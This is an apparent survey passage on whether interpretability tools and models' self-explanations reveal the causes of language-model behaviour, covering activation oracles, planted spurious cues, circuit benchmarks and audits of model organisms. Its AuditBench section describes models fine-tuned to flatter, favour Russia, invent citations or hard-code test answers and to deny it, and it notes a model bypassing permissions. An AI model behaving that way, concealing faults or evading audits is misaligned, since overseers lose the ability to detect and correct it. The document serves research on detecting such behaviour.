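Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation. A sparse autoencoder lists the labelled features active at chosen words.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this either with the transcript alone or with up to five uses of one tool. These are the AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, with three different predictors:

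| Information given | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers allowed more tool calls or returned more of the activations. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

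The predictors did use the tools' output. Karvonen and colleagues report that in the random-number case, the autoencoder described the model as probably generating a whole number between "min" and "max", which correctly pointed to the names. In another case, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel that the user hadn't named, and it chose "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing the setting removed the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and after reading them, the predictor lowered its probability that the setting mattered from 0.56 to 0.32.

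The tools tended to make Opus predict that edits would not change the behaviour. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

The tool outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever included a statement that one caused the other. Among 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output contained an explicit causal statement for only three (0.6%). Weaker hints of a connection appeared for 47% of those claims, but also for 30% of claims whose edit had no effect. Adding these hints to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001.

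Karvonen and colleagues deliberately excluded patching and steering. The correct answer to each question is the result of an intervention on the prompt, so a predictor that could edit the prompt could run the experiment itself, and one that could change activations could come close to doing so. The null result therefore applies only to methods that read activations. The highest possible score is also unknown, since some of these effects may be impossible to predict without an experiment.

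The researchers suggest several reasons for the result. Activations may not contain enough information about what causes what, in which case a tool would have to examine the network's weights or circuits. Current tools may fail to extract information that is there, or the predictors may need better ways of using the tools. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The same kinds of tools have helped investigators with models trained to hide a particular behaviour. In those models, the tools can reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the causes CHIVE finds are mostly visible in the prompt.

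Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. The models named the published cause in their first three guesses in 60% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model and the case. The descriptions didn't mention the cause, but the researchers knew it and could have hinted at it unintentionally.

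Anyone who can run the model can make the edit instead of predicting its effect, so the evaluation matters as a stand-in for questions that are harder to check, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. Anthropic's system cards use activation-reading tools on such questions. One card concluded that a model regarded its bypassing of permissions as legitimate, which is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought this illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as only suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention. They add that the behaviour in system cards is often more sophisticated than a coding slip, and that a network may represent it more clearly.

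Activations can also help predict what a model will write, which is a different task from predicting the effect of an edit. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a test with 489 multiple-choice questions about responses that a model had not yet written, such as how a response would begin. An activation oracle answered 71% correctly, compared with 48% for a separate language model that read only the prompt. But the oracle's training had included predicting behaviour, and the questions came from its developers' own dataset.

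### Explanations that models write about themselves

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more encouraging result for models' own explanations. They gave 18 models records from seven datasets and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation, for example on whether a patient had heart disease. The "edited" input was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two attributes. Five other language models predicted the answer to it, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

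normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 10/30, or 33%. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, which corresponds to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. It was lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0% on average) and highest for diabetes (42.8%).

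Explanations misled every predictor in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6–9% for the largest ones. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not actively intervening. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

Karvonen and colleagues' main experiment tested tools, but they also had models explain their own behaviour, and those explanations didn't help predictors. Differences between the tasks probably account for much of the difference between the two studies' results. When a model judges a patient from a short list of attributes, its explanation can identify which attributes counted and in which direction, and a predictor can apply that directly to the next patient. CHIVE selects surprising behaviour in long and messy transcripts, including mistakes the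 model may not have recognised. Mayne and colleagues also didn't use the strongest available predictors, so explanations could improve the predictions more.

A further experiment by Mayne and colleagues weakens the link between their score and faithfulness. They replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer and was explaining its own decision. The normalised gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. An outside model's explanation therefore provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. As with the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study, shared ideas about what matters in such a judgement can produce accurate predictions. Only the small remaining advantage could reflect knowledge specific to the model.

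### Training models to predict the effect of edits

Without special training, even strong models can mispredict how a simple edit will affect their answers. Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a maths problem, which changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10. When asked, both models predicted that the edit would not change their answer.

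Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to improve the reasoning text itself. They rewarded a model for chains of thought that let a second model predict its answer to an altered question. In the hint setting, the altered question was the same one without the hint. They scored the second model by

√(share of influential hints it detects × share of other hints it correctly clears)

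so that it could not do well by always blaming the hint. Training raised this score by about 35 points. On one dataset, the second model detected 87% of influential hints instead of 12%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases.

With more general edits, such as changing "most" to "least" or asking the same question about something else, the gain in accuracy was only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even this was because the model's answers had become easier to predict without its reasoning. Hase and Potts trained separately for hints and for general edits, and neither kind of training helped with the other. Training on hints evidently taught the model to report one kind of influence rather than influences in general. It did little for hints against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, where the score rose from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for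 hints in favour of an answer.

Training on CHIVE's more varied data gave broader results. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own transcripts and trained them to answer yes or no to claims about edits, using about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The larger model had investigated itself, so it could not simply be learning from a stronger model. Both models improved on new CHIVE investigations, on transcripts from a different source, and on hints, which the training had not targeted.

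The hint results also show why accuracy and AUROC can differ. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing a user's opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where removing the opinion did change the answer and 9% of those where it didn't. Qwen3.5-397B never predicted a change before training, and afterwards predicted one in only 11% of the cases where the answer did change. Its probabilities ranked the cases much better than its yes-or-no answers did.

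On the filtered CHIVE claims, the trained models roughly matched Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts, with AUROC differences of at most 0.03. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the trained models confidently described effects that often didn't exist.

Training can also change the behaviour that a model is learning to describe. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested this by regenerating the training explanations at every step so that a chosen share of them matched the model's current behaviour. When the share was 70% or more, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. When the share was 60% or less, they didn't match either behaviour well.

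*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* introduces a separate role, called the observer, to explain the behavior of the assistant that talks to users. Both run on the same network, but the researchers reward the observer only for accurate answers about the assistant. They trained an observer on Qwen3.6-27B and tested it on five tasks, such as detecting lies and detecting cheating on coding tests. Its average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcripts, 0.796 for activation oracles and 0.776 for asking the assistant directly.

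The observer's advantage was largest on the two tasks about edits. In one, it predicts whether the assistant's moral verdict would change if the user hadn't given an opinion. But the observer practiced on CHIVE's edits only in the second stage of training, and it already scored about 0.907 after the first, in which it answered general questions about the assistant's responses. The second stage taught it to reason before answering, which raised its score with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, still below its score without reasoning. The test for cheating also had only 40 items.

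### Testing for privileged access

A model that predicts its own behaviour well may only have learned what it tends to do, as an outsider could. If it has privileged access, it also uses information about its internal state that outsiders lack. To test for this, researchers train the model and a second model on the same data about the first model's behaviour. If the first model then predicts that behaviour better than the second does, privileged access is a possible explanation.

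Karvonen and colleagues ran this test in both directions with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 23,944 examples each time. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction either. Felix Binder and colleagues, who popularised the test in 2024, had found that models could predict some properties of their own responses better than other models could, but not whether a hint would influence them.

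Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did find that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, including on hints and with the same two models Karvonen's team used. In their main task, models learned to describe which texts activate a given internal feature of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's own descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with reference labels, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B's.

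The other scores in that task suggest that being similar to the target model matters more than being the same model. Llama 3 8B, a close relative, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Each model received the feature as a list of numbers in the target's format, so a model with a different format had to learn to read it as well as describe it. With hints, the models read ordinary text, so this difficulty can't explain the conflict with Karvonen's team.

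The introspective-oversight researchers also report evidence of privileged access. Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored 0.684 and 0.647, far below the observer's 0.907. However, the outside model scored 0.828 by reading transcripts, without any of this training, so the two cross-trained models may have done poorly for reasons unrelated to access. Repeating the experiment with one of them as the target would help test this, just as Karvonen and colleagues tested both directions in their own experiment.

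Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li's. The effect may be fragile, or it may appear only after a model has learned the target's general habits, which takes more data when the edits are as varied as CHIVE's. Even a real advantage would count as self-knowledge only if it held up against a strict baseline. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) studies twelve models from six developers. It compares each model's descriptions of itself with other models' behavior and argues that those descriptions are mostly generic.

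## Testing the tests on models with planted reasons

When an intervention test contradicts an explanation, either of them may be wrong. Guided Backpropagation failed the weight-randomisation test but did well when researchers blurred the regions it ranked highest. Nobody could settle which result to trust, because nobody knew what the classifiers relied on. Researchers therefore also test their methods on models with a planted reason, a cause of behaviour that they built in on purpose. They have several ways to plant one:

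- They add a spurious cue to the training data, such as a hospital tag on every X-ray of one class.
- They edit a language model so that it holds a chosen false fact.
- They compile a known program into a network's weights, or train a network to compute its answers the way the program does.
- They fine-tune a language model to behave in some unusual way and to deny it.

### A hospital tag on the X-rays

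Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a cue to the pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier had learned the cue, they added it to pictures that the classifier had put in other classes:

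spurious score = share of these pictures that now go into the cue's class

They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues. This check is itself a counterfactual edit, so even the "known" reason is established by an intervention. But pasting a tag onto an X-ray is much simpler than most of the interventions being tested.

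The researchers then compared saliency maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. These are the average similarities (SSIM) for pictures that contain the tag:

| Method | Hand X-rays, classifier uses tag | Hand X-rays, classifier ignores tag | Dogs, classifier uses tag | Dogs, classifier ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
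| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided Backpropagation marked the tag best when the classifier used it. But all four methods also marked the tag when the classifier ignored it, so only the difference in scores between the two conditions is informative to a user. That difference was at most 0.21 on hand X-rays and at most 0.07 on dog images, where the plain gradient scored higher when the classifier ignored the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

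A user who doesn't suspect a tag may also look only at pictures without one. On untagged hand X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation maps from the two classifiers had a similarity of 0.75, so even comparing them would reveal little. The other methods' maps were less similar (0.35 to 0.39), but a real user has no clean classifier to compare with, and a difference between maps wouldn't identify a tag as the cause. No correct map could mark a tag that isn't in the picture, so this result reflects a limit on what anyone can learn from a map of one picture more than it suggests that the maps are unfaithful.

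Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that the user chooses. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it did not detect the blur.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw no explanation gave the defective classifier a median of 4, even when the researchers had warned them about possible cues. Unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or a ranking of influential training pictures gave it a median of 3. Those who saw the ranking also gave the sound classifier a 3, so the ranking apparently made them more doubtful in general. Only people who were warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the defective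 classifier, with a median of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation method on such cues.

### Edited facts

Researchers can use planted reasons to check faithfulness metrics as well as explanations. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made pairs of models that should give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they edited one copy of a language model to represent Rihanna as a researcher and a second copy to represent her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

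In most of their experiments, they made the edit by putting the new fact in the prompt, and they used explanations written in advance. They scored each metric by its diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = share of pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score

They used four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions. In a counting question, for instance, a model has to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. If an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture, the answer is still two. Each cell gives the result for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B:

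| Metric | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting random words | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
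| Truncating the reasoning | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Replacing it with filler | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes to it | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing it | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

CC-SHAP compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. Simulatability here concerns the model's original answer, not its answers to edited inputs.

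A random metric that never gave ties would score 0.50. Only paraphrasing scored above 0.50 in all eight cases, and the margin was statistically significant in five. No metric scored significantly above 0.50 on the multi-step questions.

The scores near zero overstate how badly the tests do, because a tie counts as a miss. The random-word and simulatability tests give coarse verdicts, so they usually score both explanations the same. With inserted words, a tie is almost guaranteed, since an explanation written in advance is unlikely to mention a random word. When Zaman and Srivastava turned the filler test into a yes-or-no metric, its score for Qwen on facts fell from 0.82 to 0.01. This supports Siegel and colleagues' case for measuring shifts in probability.

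Scores well below 0.50 on the graded metrics need another explanation, because there the metric rated the unfaithful text as more faithful. These metrics may measure something other than the difference between the paired texts. Truncation tests whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, whereas the pairs differ in whether the reasoning matches the fact the model holds. If the prompt already contains "Rihanna is a researcher", deleting a sentence that repeats it may barely change the model's answer. The low scores would then show that a metric of causal faithfulness is a poor measure of explanatory faithfulness, but not that it measures causal faithfulness poorly.

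The planting also didn't always work. The faithful explanation should be less surprising to a model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was on the fact-checking task, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. CC-SHAP's 0.94 for Gemma, the highest score in the table, comes from the task where the supposedly correct answers are least certain.

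### Texts with known causes

In *LIBERTy* (2026), Toker, Calderon and colleagues controlled how the input text was produced instead of what the model had learned. They wrote a causal model for each of three kinds of text: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, posts describing symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. In the job dataset, for example, gender affects an applicant's quality only through things like education and work experience. A program draws a value for each concept in the causal model, and GPT-4o writes a text with those values.

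To change one concept, the researchers keep all the random influences fixed, let the change affect whatever depends on that concept, and have GPT-4o write the text again. The reference effect is then

effect = model's output for the new text − its output for the original text

This is an effect on the model under test, measured with better-controlled edits. It is not a planted reason in the strict sense, because the known causal model describes the texts, not the network. Matton and colleagues' edits changed one concept and kept the rest, but here changing an applicant's gender may also change their work experience, so the result is gender's total effect rather than just its direct effect.

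Toker and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on five models. They measured each method's error (0 is perfect) and how often it put two effects in the right order (1 is perfect, and random guessing would give about 0.5). The best method searched existing texts for a similar one that had the changed concept, using a network fine-tuned on the task to judge similarity. Its error was 0.34 and its ordering score was 0.74. Having a language model rewrite the text gave an error of 0.55 and an ordering score of 0.49.

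An earlier benchmark, which used edits written by people, ranked these approaches in the opposite order. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models' edits looked more accurate than they were on that benchmark because the models are good at imitating how a person would edit a short restaurant review. The ranking of explanation methods therefore depended on who wrote the reference edits.

### Networks with a known circuit

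Researchers who study a network's internals can plant a whole computation in it. *Tracr* (2023) describes software that compiles a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The compiled network implements the program exactly, but it is unnatural. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of its weights and activations are zero and that it uses only a small part of its capacity.

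They instead trained 86 small networks to follow known circuits, 85 of which came from compiled programs. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and rewarded the network when its output matched the program's after the same swap. They also penalised it if swapping any part outside the circuit changed the output. Without this penalty, a network could match the program while doing some of the computation outside the circuit. Because swaps define the correct answer, methods based on patching might have an advantage.

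Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study network internals, used a network of this kind to compare patching with cheaper estimates. Exact patching needs a separate run for every connection in the network. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient of the output with respect to that activation

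A more careful version averages gradients over several steps between the two runs. All the results below are for the indirect-object task:

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gradients averaged between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
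| Gradients averaged between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The planted-circuit column gives the AUROC for telling the circuit's connections from the others. Nobody knows the true circuit in the other two models, so those columns measure how far circuits of different sizes are from reproducing the full model's behaviour:

distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the share of the behaviour that remains when the circuit contains a fraction k of the connections.

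Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the planted circuit, where it mostly ranked the true connections below the false ones. So even if a method finds a circuit that reproduces one model's behaviour almost perfectly, that isn't good evidence that it finds true circuits elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing several together.

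These scores come from only one planted network, and random rankings scored 0.44 on it instead of the expected 0.5, so the smaller differences in that column mean little. The ranking of methods also changes between benchmarks. On 16 compiled programs, Gupta and colleagues found that a patching-based search did well, averaged gradients were competitive with it, and the plain gradient estimate did poorly. Only averaged gradients did well on both benchmarks.

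*MIB* also tested methods for finding where a model stores a variable, such as the continent a city is in, without a planted answer to check them against. For that variable in Gemma-2 2B, distributed alignment search had an average interchange accuracy of 75%, compared with 66% for a selection of individual neurons and 64% for sparse-autoencoder features. Across the benchmark, sparse-autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons. But when the researchers looked for a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition, every method did badly, and on Gemma the results were at chance. The experiment can't show whether the methods missed the variable or the model adds in some other way and has no such variable.

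*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants were much more successful at finding variables because they used non-linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues' objection to complicated mappings applies here too, and a planted network that lacks the variable would be a good control.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

A harder test is to find a planted behaviour without knowing what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing a model with that behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate good denials or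 with a stronger method that also penalised confessions. These combinations gave 56 models.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and tool:

| What the auditor had | Successful audits (%) |
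|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Choosing the reply's first words, with many generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools only change how the auditor prompts the model. They work because a second language model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. When the auditor wrote its own prompts, the same three techniques gave 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat.

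Tools that read or change activations helped only on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. For these, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. They could still be useful in particular cases. The auditor uncovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat, 8 with sparse-autoencoder features and 14 with an activation oracle, though it did so in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

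The auditor sometimes missed evidence that was available. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. Its sparse-autoencoder features referred to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor asked only general questions about code. Steering towards honesty instead misled the auditor, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

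*AuditBench* measures how well tools suggest hypotheses. An auditor who discovers that a model flatters people has identified a behaviour but hasn't shown what caused any particular reply. Allowing ten guesses also makes common faults easier to find, so a useful baseline would be ten guesses from an auditor who had never seen the model.

### How far planted results carry over

Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the animals biologists study in place of people. A model organism's value depends on whether its planted behaviour resembles one that arises in ordinary training.

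In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that differences in activations between model organisms and the original models revealed the planted behaviour, even on unrelated text. They ran 33 model organisms and the original models on random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the averaged difference corresponded to words like "culinary", and adding it to the activations produced text about cakes.

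An agent with this information and five chances to query the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only query them identified it for 39%, even with 50 chances. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. A tool that finds planted behaviours may therefore be detecting a side effect of narrow training that natural behaviours lack.

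To test why the trace exists, the researchers replaced each activation's component along the difference with the original model's value. The fine-tuned models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better. This suggests overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can predict the examples better by always making cake-related text more likely. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though one model also learned the false facts less well.

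In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easy it is to read. They trained 61 small models, of about a billion parameters each, to hold false beliefs about cakes, favour Italian food or bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a model might be easier to read just because its behaviour was stronger.

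Readability still varied greatly, and the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation. One of the seven methods put the quirk into the data from a model's original training on preferred responses. This method is closer to how a natural quirk might arise, and it usually produced some of the least readable models.

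Szablewski and colleagues trained another 96 models on the outputs of other models, most of which were organisms from the first set. Among models that showed a quirk equally strongly, activation oracles identified it in 16.3% of cases for those trained on an organism's outputs, compared with 41.1% for those trained directly. They suggest that direct training leaves a detectable trace partly because its data is stylistically odd, and that a model trained on another's ordinary responses doesn't pick up that oddness.

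Mixing in unrelated data was a less dependable remedy than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to identify in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four. The two teams' results do not completely conflict, because a tool closer to the one Minder's team used gave somewhat lower readings after mixing.

These findings offer one explanation for why activation-reading tools can succeed on model organisms but add nothing on CHIVE's natural behaviours, though they don't prove it, because CHIVE also tested a different question. They also mean that success on one set of organisms is weak evidence until it holds across several ways of planting the behaviour, including the hard ones.

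Planting can also make a good method look bad. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to decide on car purchases by answering only "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, it gave no reason, and audits of it were less successful than audits of a retrained version that could still hold a conversation. An evaluation that used only the damaged model would have underestimated how much an auditor can learn by questioning a model.
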